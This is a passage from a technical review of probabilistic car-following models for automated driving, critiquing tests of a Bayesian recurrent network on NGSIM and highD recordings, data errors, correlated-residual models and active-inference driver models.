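Unless $x$ is much larger than $z$, the replacement values are typically smaller and so more probable under the prior on $z$. But for a new example, the program draws a fresh $z$ and forecasts $1.25(x+z)$, which responds too strongly to the input. More data does not correct this, because every new example adds another $z$ that can be adjusted. The BRNN avoids this error because its examples share one $z$, which cannot vary with $x$.

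### From artificial systems to drivers

Failure in these tests is informative, because a method that cannot find two groups in 5,000 clean trajectories is unlikely to find them in noisy traffic. Success is weaker evidence, partly because the random-gain system contains no driver and no second vehicle. It therefore cannot test whether the BRNN predicts how a follower responds to a change in the leader's plan, such as braking. The training and test trajectories also follow the same rule, apart from the restriction to one group in the adaptation test, so the experiment does not test a change in conditions like that faced by a model trained on dry motorways and used on snow. The best setting also does not carry over to traffic, where Tang and colleagues chose α = 0.5 instead of the 1.0 used here.

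Even a test with two vehicles can make a method look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a fitting method that keeps only the simulated run closest to the recording. An earlier study had found that it recovered the true parameters almost perfectly, but that study had searched a grid of candidate values that included the true ones. Zhou and colleagues simulated followers with the randomised IDM, using a noise intensity of 0.47, which was not on the grid. The closest-run method's median estimate was 0.185. Exact maximum likelihood gave 0.468, but it was given the true values of all the other parameters. The energy score, a strictly proper score that needs only simulated runs, gave 0.382 from one trajectory and 0.453 from twelve.

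The method based on the energy score also produced the 90% bands that were far too narrow for real drivers. Unlike those drivers, the simulated followers obeyed the IDM exactly, apart from the noise. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the poor coverage to this mismatch, which adjusting the noise alone cannot fix.

Combining real inputs with simulated behaviour can close part of the gap. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) takes inputs from 13 tables of real data and generates the outputs from three families of known random functions, with four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage. It uses the resulting tasks to test 17 methods of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A similar test for the BRNN could place simulated followers behind recorded leaders. It could also include drivers who change their behaviour partway through,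 a case that Tang and colleagues left for later work.

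## Tests on recorded highway traffic

Tang and colleagues tested the BRNN on traffic recordings from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme. The recordings show about 500 m of Interstate 80 (I-80) in Emeryville, California. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), researchers filmed the six eastbound lanes on 13 April 2005 with seven cameras on top of a 30-storey building, and software extracted each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. The 45 minutes of data cover the build-up of afternoon congestion and the full congestion that followed.

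### Forecasts over six seconds

Tang and colleagues trained four versions of the BRNN, which differed only in the length of their training rollouts (1, 10, 20 or 30 steps of 0.2 s). They compared these with a 20-component GMM policy. They forecast 100 randomly chosen test trajectories over 6 s and averaged the log likelihood per time step. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation across trajectories.

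| Model | First 3 s | Last 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| BRNN, 1-step training | −3.27 ± 13.51 | −4.95 ± 4.76 |
| BRNN, 10-step training | −2.30 ± 5.50 | −3.43 ± 1.15 |
| BRNN, 20-step training | −2.13 ± 2.78 | −3.45 ± 0.90 |
| BRNN, 30-step training | −2.09 ± 2.03 | −3.39 ± 0.86 |
| GMM | −1.89 ± 2.59 | −3.46 ± 0.96 |

Lengthening the training rollouts from one step to ten improved both scores a lot. Going from ten to thirty improved predictions for the first three seconds somewhat and made almost no difference to those for the last three.

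The GMM did better over the first three seconds, by 0.20, and the 30-step BRNN did better over the last three, by 0.07. Over the full 6 s the GMM was slightly ahead, at −2.68 per step against −2.74. The leads in both halves could be due to chance, because with 100 trajectories the standard errors are about 0.20 and 0.26 for the first three seconds and 0.09 and 0.10 for the last three. Both models forecast the same trajectories, so comparing them trajectory by trajectory might have shown which was better, but the paper reports no such comparison.

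Tang and colleagues attribute the GMM's good performance to the simplicity of the task, since car-following has little variance. Drivers in a queue mostly keep doing what they were just doing, and the BRNN's ten input states show the driver's last nine speed changes. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained other driving policies on NGSIM data and found that those given their own previous action learned to rely on it too heavily. A model that relies on previous actions can score well for a few seconds without having learned much about how drivers respond to the car ahead.

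The test also covers only ten minutes of driving, in 100 forecasts of 6 s each. If one trajectory in 100 contained a dangerously slow response, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none. Tang and colleagues do not report how often the recorded speeds fell inside the forecast's 90% bands, so the BRNN's calibration on real traffic is unknown. They also do not compare the BRNN with a simple baseline, such as the IDM or a forecast of constant speed.

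### Adapting to individual drivers

For the adaptation test, Tang and colleagues used 44 test trajectories, each 90 steps (18 s) long. They updated the network with the particle filter after 6 s and again after 12 s, and scored the forecast of the last 6 s.

| Model | First 3 s: before → after | Last 3 s: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BRNN, 1-step training | −4.71 → −191.13 | −7.34 → −40.90 |
| BRNN, 10-step training | −2.00 → −3.25 | −3.83 → −6.20 |
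| BRNN, 20-step training | −2.08 → −2.10 | −3.52 → −3.56 |
| BRNN, 30-step training | −2.00 → −1.94 | −3.55 → −3.50 |
| GMM (no adaptation) | −1.89 | −3.69 |

A Gaussian forecast loses $k^2/2$ in log likelihood when the outcome lies $k$ standard deviations from its mean, so the fall of 186 per step in the first row is equivalent to missing by about 19 standard deviations at every step.

The likely cause is a mismatch between training and adaptation. The filter needs single sampled networks that fit 30 consecutive actions, but single-step training only requires a sampled network to fit one. Few samples then fit all 30 actions well, and the refitted bell curves become far too narrow. Predictions worsened most in the first three seconds of the rollout, which is consistent with this explanation. If the cause had been small errors building up, the last three seconds would have worsened most.

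Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the success of the 30-step model, which learned a policy that holds over the whole horizon and so suits a filter that assumes the policy stays the same. They add that the cause is hard to analyse rigorously, but the damage does shrink steadily as the training rollouts get longer, which supports their explanation. The result concerns how well the model and the filter fit each other, and it is not evidence that drivers keep the same policy. Drivers have little reason to change policy during 18 s in a slow queue, and the test was not limited to drivers who became distracted halfway through. Tang and colleagues accept that the assumption might fail on real roads.

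Adaptation brought only small improvements of 0.06 and 0.05, about the size of the standard errors, which are roughly 0.11 for the first three seconds and 0.05 for the last three. Without adaptation, the 20-step model scored −3.52 over the last three seconds, almost the same as the adapted 30-step model. After adaptation, the 30-step BRNN led the GMM by 0.19 over those seconds, but it had already led by 0.14 before adaptation.

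This is disappointing because, in the experiment that Zhou and colleagues analysed, much of the variation in following behaviour came from stable differences between drivers. Perhaps 12 s of queueing provides too little information about a driver, or the filter discards too much of the information it extracts.

### Errors in the I-80 recordings

Researchers found serious faults in the NGSIM datasets, which the Federal Highway Administration had called the most detailed and accurate field data collected for traffic simulation up to that time. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps and vehicles that suddenly jump forwards, backwards or sideways. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced a newer collection filmed by drone over German motorways, rejects the raw NGSIM trajectories as unfit for further analysis, partly because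 they contain collisions that never happened.

Small position errors matter because speed and acceleration come from differences between positions. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, show how the noise grows. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and the positions are $dt$ apart, then

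$$\sigma_v^2=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2\,dt^2},\qquad \sigma_a^2=\frac{6\,\sigma_x^2}{dt^4}$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_a$ are the resulting errors in speed and acceleration. An error of 5 cm at intervals of 0.1 s becomes 0.35 m/s in speed and 12 m/s² in acceleration, which is more than tyres on a dry road can produce. About 10% of the accelerations published for I-80 and its sister dataset from Los Angeles lie beyond ±3 m/s².

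Thiemann and colleagues also found that the published speeds tend to cluster at values about 0.7 m/s apart. A driver who slows steadily at 1 m/s² may therefore appear to hold one speed for 0.7 s and then drop to the next. Over one of the BRNN's 0.2 s steps, that drop looks like braking at 3.5 m/s². Tang and colleagues do not mention cleaning the data, so their policies may have learned that drivers alternate between holding their speed and braking firmly. A mixture of 20 bell curves can easily fit this pattern, with one narrow curve at zero and others at the jumps. Some of the GMM's lead in the first three seconds could come from fitting this artefact.

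Other errors depend on where a car is on the road. *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (Coifman and Li, 2024) reports that the views of neighbouring cameras overlap slightly, although the NGSIM researchers had assumed that they met exactly. A car crossing a boundary therefore seems to cover the overlap twice, so its recorded speed rises and falls whatever the driver does. The leader crosses the boundary first and the follower a second or two later, so the follower appears to copy the leader's change of speed after a plausible delay, and a network cannot distinguish this from a real reaction.

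The recordings are also unreliable when traffic is braking, which is when accurate data matters most for planning. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compares the data with the original video and finds tracking errors at almost every shockwave (a wave of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic). *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) follows one truck over 80 m of I-80 and finds its reported position wrong by up to 7.3 m, more than a quarter of the 25 m gap in the earlier braking example.

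A few such errors could change which model scores higher. If a tracking fault puts one recorded step ten standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian forecast, it lowers the log likelihood of that step by 50. Averaged over 15 steps and 100 trajectories, the drop is 0.033, nearly half of the BRNN's lead in the last three seconds. A model with a wider forecast at that step would lose much less.

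Smoothing removes noise but also distorts the behaviour of interest. Thiemann and colleagues averaged accelerations with weights that fade over 4 s on either side of each moment. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, the filtered deceleration peaks at only about 1.4 m/s² and starts seconds before the driver touches the pedal. That may be acceptable for traffic statistics, but it would ruin an estimate of reaction time.

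In *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, Montanino and Punzo rebuild the trajectory around each physically impossible acceleration, then filter out the remaining noise while keeping positions, speeds and accelerations consistent with one another. In *Graph Convolution Networks for Probabilistic Modeling of Driving Acceleration*, Su, Beling and colleagues (2019) trained their model on a reconstructed version of the first 15 minutes of the I-80 data because the reconstruction corrects extreme accelerations.

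However, *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) concludes that cleaning the published numbers cannot repair them. The argument is convincing, because filtering a trajectory to make it plausible does not recover what the driver did. For their 2024 paper, Coifman and Li therefore re-extracted the first 15 minutes from the video by hand. The new data lack the false peaks at the camera boundaries and contain 23% more vehicles. Repeating the comparison between the BRNN and the GMM on these tracks would be a much better test than the original.

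### A Bayesian network on German motorways

The highD recordings avoid the boundary problem because a single hovering drone films each stretch of about 420 m. *Bayesian Generative Models for Capturing Uncertainties in Driver Behavior Prediction*, a Stanford student project by Li and Jamgochian, used these recordings to test a second Bayesian design. Their model is an LSTM, a recurrent network with an internal memory. It takes 10 s of a car's positions and its distance and time to the car ahead, and forecasts the car's position over the next 4 s. Each weight has its own Gaussian, which they fitted by variational Bayes, the method that corresponds to α near 0. Unlike the BRNN, the network predicts positions directly, with no vehicle dynamics.

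The researchers compared the Bayesian LSTM with the same LSTM using fixed weights. The two had about the same root-mean-square error (RMSE) for the central forecast. The Bayesian version had a lower root weighted square error (RWSE), and the RWSE was lower still when the researchers adjusted the weight distribution to each batch of data during training. They report these results only as bar charts.

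RWSE averages the squared error over the whole forecast distribution instead of measuring it from the centre. Li and Jamgochian present it as a measure of confidence that penalises confident mistakes. Expanding the square shows what it rewards:

$$\text{RWSE}^2=\text{RMSE}^2+\text{average variance of the forecast}$$

For a given central forecast, the score is best when the variance is zero, the same flaw that Zhou and colleagues found in averaging the squared errors of simulated runs. Suppose a model's errors in one direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, and two forecasts share the same centre:

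| | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast standard deviation | 1.0 m | 0.1 m |
| RMSE | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| RWSE | 1.41 m | 1.00 m |
| Outcomes inside the 90% band | 90% | 13% |
| Average log likelihood | −1.42 | −48.6 |

RWSE gives the narrow forecast a better score, although a planner that relied on it would be wrong about the car's position nearly nine times in ten. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness. Unlike sharpness, calibration depends on the outcomes as well as the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, so a gain in sharpness means little without a calibration check, which Li and Jamgochian left to future work.

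The Bayesian forecast may be overconfident. Averaging over many networks normally adds variance because their predictions differ, so the Bayesian forecast should be narrower only if the networks learned a much lower noise level or the averaging left out those differences.

The data preparation may also have made narrow forecasts look safe. The model needs 14 s of each track, 10 s as input and 4 s to predict, but cars faster than 30 m/s cross the drone's view in less time than that. Li and Jamgochian extended tracks that lasted 8 to 14 s by extrapolating the car's forward position. If they added the extension at the end, the networks were partly predicting an extrapolation, which is far more regular than real driving.

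### Why replaying a recording cannot test a planner

All the drivers in the I-80 recordings are human, so Tang and colleagues treated the lead car as the automated car and its recorded movements as its plan. This can show whether the BRNN predicts people who follow other people, but not whether people follow an automated car in the same way. Newer recordings by Mahmassani, Monzer and colleagues could help answer that question. They used helicopters and overpasses to film automated vehicles among human drivers, including on a motorway in Chicago. The vehicles ranged from Level 1, which assists with either steering or speed, to Level 3, which drives itself under limited conditions.

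Even perfect recordings of automated cars would not be enough to test a planner, because they show only how followers responded to what the leader actually did. Brown and colleagues distinguish motion prediction, which forecasts how a vehicle's current situation will develop, from traffic simulation, which explores many possible situations to find weaknesses in the vehicle's planner. Recordings can be used to score predictions, but simulated drivers must respond to actions that nobody took in the recording.

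Suppose a recorded leader drives on at 20 m/s with a follower 25 m behind, and a planner that takes over the leader brakes at 6 m/s² instead. The replayed follower keeps its recorded speed and hits the leader after 2.9 s. This would happen whether the real driver was attentive or asleep, so the collision is not evidence of whether the plan is safe. Su and colleagues use this kind of replay to score a predicted car over 10 s while every other vehicle follows its recorded path. The method works reasonably well while the predicted car stays close to its own recorded path, but a planner that chooses a different maneuver deliberately moves its car off that path.

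Kuefler and colleagues added emergency braking to the replayed cars to prevent such collisions. A car switches to the IDM as soon as the formula calls for braking harder than 2 m/s². With their settings, the follower in this example would start to brake about 0.4 s after the leader. The average driver in the earlier example takes 1.0 s, and some take far longer. The added braking suited their purpose of evaluating a model of the car in front, but it would make almost any braking plan look safe. The planner's risk depends on drivers who fall between followers who never react and followers who react almost at once. Simulating these drivers requires a driver model, and the accuracy of the test then depends on the accuracy of that model.

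### Trajectory predictors in 2026

The BRNN's traffic results date from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest, but recent work still uses its basic design. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, October 2026) also places a learned model inside known vehicle equations. Its network takes 3 s of motion from highD for a car and its neighbours, combines the vehicles through a graph of their relative positions, and forecasts 5 s ahead. For each future step, it outputs one Gaussian for the car's acceleration and another for its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns. The program draws samples from these and passes them through a kinematic bicycle model to obtain positions.

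Chugh and Dorn use two approximations to a Bayesian posterior that take less computation than learning a distribution for every weight. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of one trained network each time it makes a forecast, so that repeated forecasts come from slightly different networks. The second is a deep ensemble. For both, they divide the total variance as Depeweg and colleagues did. The ensemble predicted trajectories more accurately than the original network, which did not estimate uncertainty.

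They also note that most trajectory predictors still return only point estimates, and recommend scoring log likelihood, coverage and calibration error alongside position error. Benchmarks for large predictors that use road maps often score only the closest of several predicted trajectories. This rewards variety, but a forecast gets the same score whether it gives a late-braking trajectory a probability of 1% or 50%. A planner would treat the two very differently.

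Since neither approximation guarantees calibration, Chugh and Dorn add a correction called conformal prediction. It uses a separate set of recordings to measure how far outcomes fell from the forecasts, relative to the forecast spread, then scales the forecast regions until they contain the desired share of outcomes. They report that both versions can reach the desired coverage on highD. This is an advance on the 2019 tests, which did not check coverage.

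However, the guarantee holds only on average across all situations. If hard braking makes up 2% of the data, regions that cover 91.5% of outcomes in ordinary driving and only 15% under hard braking still cover 90% overall. The guarantee also requires new traffic to resemble the recordings used for the correction, which may not be the case when the car ahead is automated.

The design has other drawbacks for a planner. The network does not take the automated car's plan as input, so the planner cannot use it to compare a gentle stop with a hard one. Within each network, the program draws the acceleration noise independently at every step, which makes the forecast too narrow if a driver's deviations last. The sampled accelerations also do not feed back into the network, so a simulated driver who drifts towards the car in front does not brake harder in response.

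## What traffic recordings show about the randomness of drivers

A model given the gap, the follower's speed and the relative speed still mispredicts the follower's acceleration. The residual is the difference between the recorded and predicted acceleration. Many models, including Chugh and Dorn's network, draw an independent residual at every time step. In recordings, however, a driver who brakes slightly harder than predicted at one moment is usually still doing so a moment later. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) describes this as driving persistence and warns that ignoring it biases a fitted model's parameters.

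### How long a deviation lasts

Suppose a follower's acceleration deviates from the prediction with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3 m/s², and a forecast covers 6 s in 30 steps of $\Delta t$ = 0.2 s. The deviations add up in the follower's speed, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\sigma^2\,\Delta t^2\sum_{i=1}^{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\rho_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the deviations at steps $i$ and $j$. If every step is independent, only the 30 terms with $i=j$ survive, and the standard deviation is 0.3 × 0.2 × √30 ≈ 0.33 m/s. If one deviation lasts throughout, all 900 terms equal 1 and the result is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 m/s.

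| Persistence of the deviation | Spread in speed after 6 s | Spread in position after 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.33 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Length scale of 0.76 s | 0.96 m/s | 3.2 m |
| Length scale of 1.5 s | 1.3 m/s | 4.2 m |
| The whole 6 s | 1.8 m/s | 5.4 m |

The middle rows use the squared-exponential kernel from the first section, with length scales estimated from the highD recordings of German motorways. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) added a GP residual to the IDM and concluded that a driver's actions over the past five seconds help to predict the next one. Zhang (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling and Simulations of Car-Following Behaviors*, gives the length scale of that model as about 1.5 s. At that length scale, the correlation falls to 0.61 after 1.5 s and to 0.01 after 4.5 s, so almost none remains by five seconds. The shorter length scale in these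 rows comes from a newer model whose main prediction already uses the driver's history, which probably leaves less for the residual to explain.

The table leaves out the driver's corrections. A follower who drifts towards the leader will eventually ease off, so the true spreads are smaller, especially in the lower rows. Independent noise is still a poor substitute for noise that persists over time. To produce a speed spread of 0.96 m/s after 6 s, independent noise would need a standard deviation of 0.88 m/s² at every step, which would make the simulated driver keep jerking between the accelerator and the brake.

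Because a driver's deviations persist, a recording also provides less information about them. Thirty seconds at five samples per second gives 150 accelerations. With a length scale of 0.76 s, these give an estimate of the driver's average deviation only about as precise as 16 independent samples would. A method that assumes independence therefore makes the error bars on that average about three times too narrow.

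### A residual that depends on the situation

Zhang and colleagues split the follower's acceleration into three parts:

$$a_t = a_{\text{NN}}(h_t)+\delta(t)+\varepsilon_t$$

The first is the mean acceleration from a recurrent network, whose internal state $h_t$ summarises the recent gaps, speeds and relative speeds. The second, $\delta(t)$, is a GP over time that describes persistent deviations. The third is independent noise, meant to account for measurement error.

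An ordinary GP uses one length scale and one variance everywhere. Here the network outputs both at every step, along with the mean, and a Gibbs kernel combines them:

$$k(t,t')=\sigma_t\,\sigma_{t'}\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell_t\,\ell_{t'}}}{L}\;e^{-(t-t')^2/(2L^2)},\qquad L^2=\tfrac12\left(\ell_t^2+\ell_{t'}^2\right)$$

Here $\ell_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the length scale and standard deviation at time $t$. If both are constant, this reduces to the squared-exponential kernel. Deviations 1 s apart have a correlation of 0.80 if the length scale is 1.5 s at both moments, as in smooth driving, and 0.14 if it is 0.5 s at both. If the driving changes in between, so that the length scale is 1.5 s at one moment and 0.5 s at the other, the correlation is 0.52.

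In a simulation, the program conditions the GP on the residuals so far before drawing the next acceleration. Suppose the follower has just braked 0.5 m/s² harder than the network predicted. With a length scale of 0.76 s, that residual alone would shift the central forecast by 0.48 m/s² in the next step and by 0.21 m/s² a second later. The forecast adjusts to the driver's latest behaviour without changing the network's weights.

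The network learned to vary the residual's length scale and variance in plausible ways. In one example, a driver brakes suddenly and then accelerates freely, and both values rise as the road ahead clears. In another, the driver alternates between braking and accelerating, and both stay low. Zhang's explanation is that all drivers have to slow down when the car ahead brakes, but they can choose how quickly to follow when it speeds up.

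That reasoning can fail when the leader brakes hard. Every driver must slow down eventually, but some start a second later than others. If the average follower is braking at 6 m/s² and one driver has not yet reacted, that driver's residual is 6 m/s², which is 20 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s². A Gaussian model of the residual gives such a driver almost no probability, even if the modelled residuals last as long as those in ordinary driving.

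### The test on highD

Zhang and colleagues sampled the recordings five times a second and kept pairs of cars that stayed together for more than 30 s. They tested on 30 pairs that lasted more than 50 s. They ran 200 simulations of the next 10 s from start times 5 s apart, with the lead car repeating its recorded motion. They compared the Gibbs kernel with two fixed kernels (squared-exponential and Matérn, which allows rougher changes) and with independent noise. They also replaced the recurrent network with a simpler feed-forward network that received past inputs, and with an IDM with the same parameters for all drivers.

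The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in the table extends absolute error to a predicted distribution, and the energy score does the same for a series of values. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model and residual | Gap RMSE (m) | Gap CRPS (m) | Gap energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, independent | 4.50 | 2.83 | 11.67 |
| Recurrent network, squared-exponential | 1.41 | 1.36 | 5.67 |
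| Recurrent network, Matérn | 1.38 | 1.35 | 5.64 |
| Recurrent network, Gibbs | 1.38 | 1.31 | 5.57 |
| Feed-forward network, independent | 3.63 | 2.47 | 10.25 |
| Feed-forward network, Gibbs | 1.58 | 1.72 | 7.09 |
| IDM, independent | 3.09 | 4.46 | 16.86 |
| IDM, Gibbs | 2.42 | 3.64 | 13.08 |

Modeling correlation in time more than halves the recurrent network's energy score and reduces its speed error from 1.42 to 0.43 m/s. The Gibbs kernel's changing length scale, which the paper presents as its main contribution, adds little for this network, since the squared-exponential kernel already achieves 98% of the improvement in energy score. The Gibbs kernel helps the two simpler models more, perhaps because their mean predictions miss more of the situation.

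An IDM beats the recurrent network with independent noise on several measures, whether the IDM itself uses the Gibbs kernel or independent noise. The kernel therefore cannot be the reason, though Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Gibbs-kernel result that a good residual can matter more than a sophisticated network.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. CRPS and the energy score combine calibration and sharpness, and the paper does not report how often outcomes fell inside a 90% band. It is also hard to reconcile two of the figures for the IDM with the Gibbs kernel, because the CRPS for the gap (3.64 m) is larger than the RMSE (2.42 m). If both scores describe the same bell-shaped forecasts, those forecasts would need a standard deviation of about 15 m. The paper may average the two scores over the simulations differently, so comparing models on the same score is safer than comparing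 one score with another.

Because the test used only long recordings, it covered only slow traffic. A car that takes more than 50 s to cross a 420 m stretch averages less than 8.4 m/s, or about 30 km/h. The test also had only 30 pairs, so it may not have included any seriously distracted drivers.

### What the BRNN can represent

The BRNN combines a fixed sampled network with fresh noise. This mixture can match the spread in speed from an intermediate length scale at one horizon, but not at all of them. With a length scale of 0.76 s, the spread is 0.96 m/s after 6 s. The mixture gives the same spread if about 26% of the acceleration variance is permanent and the rest is independent. However, it gives 0.19 m/s instead of 0.28 m/s after 1 s, and 1.9 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s after 12 s. The early error matters more to a planner because a short gap can close within the first few seconds of hard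 braking.

This comparison slightly understates what the BRNN can do. Its policy receives the last 1.8 s of simulated states, so a random speed change at one step can influence the next action. In principle, the network could learn during training to continue a deviation for about a second. Adding a time-correlated residual would model this persistence explicitly with only a few extra parameters. The fixed draw would still be useful for differences that last the whole rollout.

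### A simple model for each driver

Kong, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration*, keep the IDM and estimate its parameters separately for each driver. The usual sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, has to start again for every driver. Their method does the expensive work in advance:

1. The program draws values for five IDM parameters and for the size of the residual, picks a stretch of a leader's motion, and simulates a follower.
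2. It trains a network to look at the simulated follower and give high probability to the parameter values that produced it.
3. Given 15 s of a real follower's driving, the trained network returns a posterior over that driver's parameters in a single pass.

Training takes at most 24,000 simulations. After a first batch of 4,000, the program favours parameter values about which the network is still uncertain and pairs them with leader movements typical of the recordings. Compared with simpler ways of choosing simulations, this lowered the energy scores by 26.5% to 41% when the residual was correlated in time, and by 4.6% to 17.5% when residuals were independent. The improvement is probably larger with correlated residuals because a persistent residual can look like a change in the driver's parameters, so the network needs informative leader movements to tell them apart.

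For the test, Kong and colleagues used highD vehicle pairs that lasted at least 40 s, with different vehicles for training, validation and testing. They simulated 10 s at a time.

| IDM parameters and residual | Gap RMSE (m) | Speed RMSE (m/s) | Gap energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per driver, Matérn | 2.46 | 0.63 | 13.45 |
| Per driver, independent | 2.63 | 0.63 | 15.51 |
| Same for all, correlated | 3.38 | 1.09 | 24.59 |
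| Same for all, independent | 3.96 | 1.04 | 26.71 |

The per-driver models clearly outperform both baselines, but the baselines use one posterior for all drivers, so the table shows the combined benefit of personalising the model and using the new method. It cannot show whether the one-pass posterior is as accurate as one obtained by running the slow method on each driver, which Kong and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. The scored windows may also overlap with the 15 s of data from which the network inferred a driver's parameters, which would make the per-driver models look more accurate than they are.

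These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the same baseline, an IDM with shared parameters and a correlated residual, had a gap error of about 2.4 m in one test and 3.4 m in the other. Relative to this baseline, the recurrent network lowered the energy score by 59%, and the personalised IDM lowered it by 45%. A flexible network seems to forecast better, but the comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

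Updating the BRNN takes more computation than the one-pass method. With 1,000 sampled networks, the number used in training, the particle filter would need 30,000 network evaluations for each 6 s update. A modern car computer could probably manage that, so speed may not be a reason to choose one method over the other. A bigger advantage of the one-pass method is that it computes each posterior from only the latest 15 s, so errors from repeated refitting cannot accumulate. It also outputs the posterior through a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a bell curve into a more complicated distribution. This preserves the correlations between parameters that the BRNN's refitting discards. However, the one-pass method does not use anything the driver did before those 15 s.

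Engineers can also interpret a posterior centred on a time gap of 1.1 s, but not a change in one of the BRNN's 6,800 weights. However, the parameter estimates depend on the assumptions about the residuals. For one driver, the version with independent residuals favoured a long standstill gap and gentle braking. With a correlated residual, the same recording gave a shorter standstill gap, stronger braking and a longer time gap. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the parameters as summaries for prediction and do not claim that they are true traits of the driver.

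The IDM's lack of a reaction time is a more serious limitation for an automated leader, because a personalised version can describe how closely someone follows but not how late they will brake. The method needs only a simulator, and a designer could add a reaction time to it fairly easily, but estimating that time from 15 s of calm driving would be much harder.

### Active inference as a rival account

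The models so far describe a driver's deviations without explaining them. Active inference, a theory from cognitive science, holds that people have an internal model of the world and act to bring about the observations they prefer. Under this theory, two drivers in the same situation may act differently because they believe different things about it.

Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control*, built a car-following model on this basis. The simulated driver receives the gap, the relative speed and the rate at which the leader's image expands in the driver's view. It uses Bayes' rule to update a belief $b$ over 20 hidden states, each of which represents a type of situation. It then scores 15 possible accelerations by their expected free energy:

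$$\mathrm{EFE}(b_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{t+1}\,\|\,\tilde P)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(o_{t+1})\big]$$

The first term measures how far the resulting belief would be from the preferred distribution $\tilde P$. The second is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next observation. The model plans 3 s ahead and chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that lead to lower free energy. After training, its preferred state was a following distance of 18 m with no difference in speed.

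Wei and colleagues used drone recordings of a 175 m stretch of highway in China. They trained on cars in the dense westbound lanes and tested on other cars there and on cars in the faster, sparser eastbound lanes. They compared their model with the IDM and two neural networks that imitate recorded actions, one of them recurrent, and trained each model from 15 random starting points.

| Test | Dense lanes | Sparse lanes |
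|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next acceleration | Active inference best | Level with both networks, ahead of the IDM |
| Simulating whole trajectories | Second to the non-recurrent network | Second to the non-recurrent network |
| Collisions with the leader | More than the IDM, which had none | None for any model |

The paper's conclusion that the model performed "comparably and in certain cases better" is fair for average driving. However, the IDM was a weak baseline in the sparse lanes because its fitted desired speed was only 12.2 m/s (44 km/h), so it would tend to slow down in faster traffic. The main position and acceleration scores also average only the middle half of the trajectories, which leaves out the worst quarter, the part that matters most for safety. In the dense lanes, the number of collisions depended heavily on the random starting point of training. The best runs had collisions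 in at most 1% of test trajectories, but others had considerably more.

The model's structure made it possible to diagnose one of the crashes. The simulated driver began to brake correctly, but its belief stopped changing even as the leader's image grew faster and faster. The recordings contained no crashes, so none of the 20 states described an imminent one. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, replaced the learned internal model with physical equations of motion and kept the learned preferences. This removed every collision in the same test, but more of the simulated trajectories strayed far from the recorded ones. The result supports the BRNN's use of known vehicle dynamics but also shows that removing collisions does not by itself make a simulated driver realistic.

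Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because a driver who likes a short gap may act the same as one who expects the gap to grow. Wei and colleagues resolve this by assuming that people's internal models are reasonably accurate. That is sensible for attentive drivers, but a distracted driver's belief about the car ahead is out of date, and the assumption makes the fitted model less likely to attribute the driver's behavior to that outdated belief.

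Researchers have since extended active-inference models to collision avoidance and intersections. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adds emotional states and reports that the resulting signals agree with earlier findings from similar scenarios. Drones cannot record drivers' beliefs or emotions, so testing these richer theories requires other data.

### Causes that recordings cannot separate

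A drone records each car once, often for less than a minute. If a follower stays 5 m further back than a model predicts, the driver may always leave that much room, may be reading a message, or may be making space for a car that is about to merge. The recorded positions and speeds can be identical in all three cases. In ordinary driving, the cause hardly matters for predicting the next 6 s, because the extra distance will probably persist. But if the leader brakes hard, a driver who is reading a message will probably respond more slowly than one who always leaves extra room.

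*Modeling car following behaviors considering driver heterogeneity* (2025) found significant differences between driving regimes as well as between driving styles, so a person's habits in one regime may not carry over to another. A model personalised using a calm stretch of driving can therefore mispredict how the same person drives in other regimes.

Zhang and colleagues list brake lights, weather, visibility and road geometry among the influences that standard trajectory data rarely include. A follower who sees brake lights two cars ahead may slow before the leader does, and this early braking would appear as driver variability in a model that receives only the gap and speeds.

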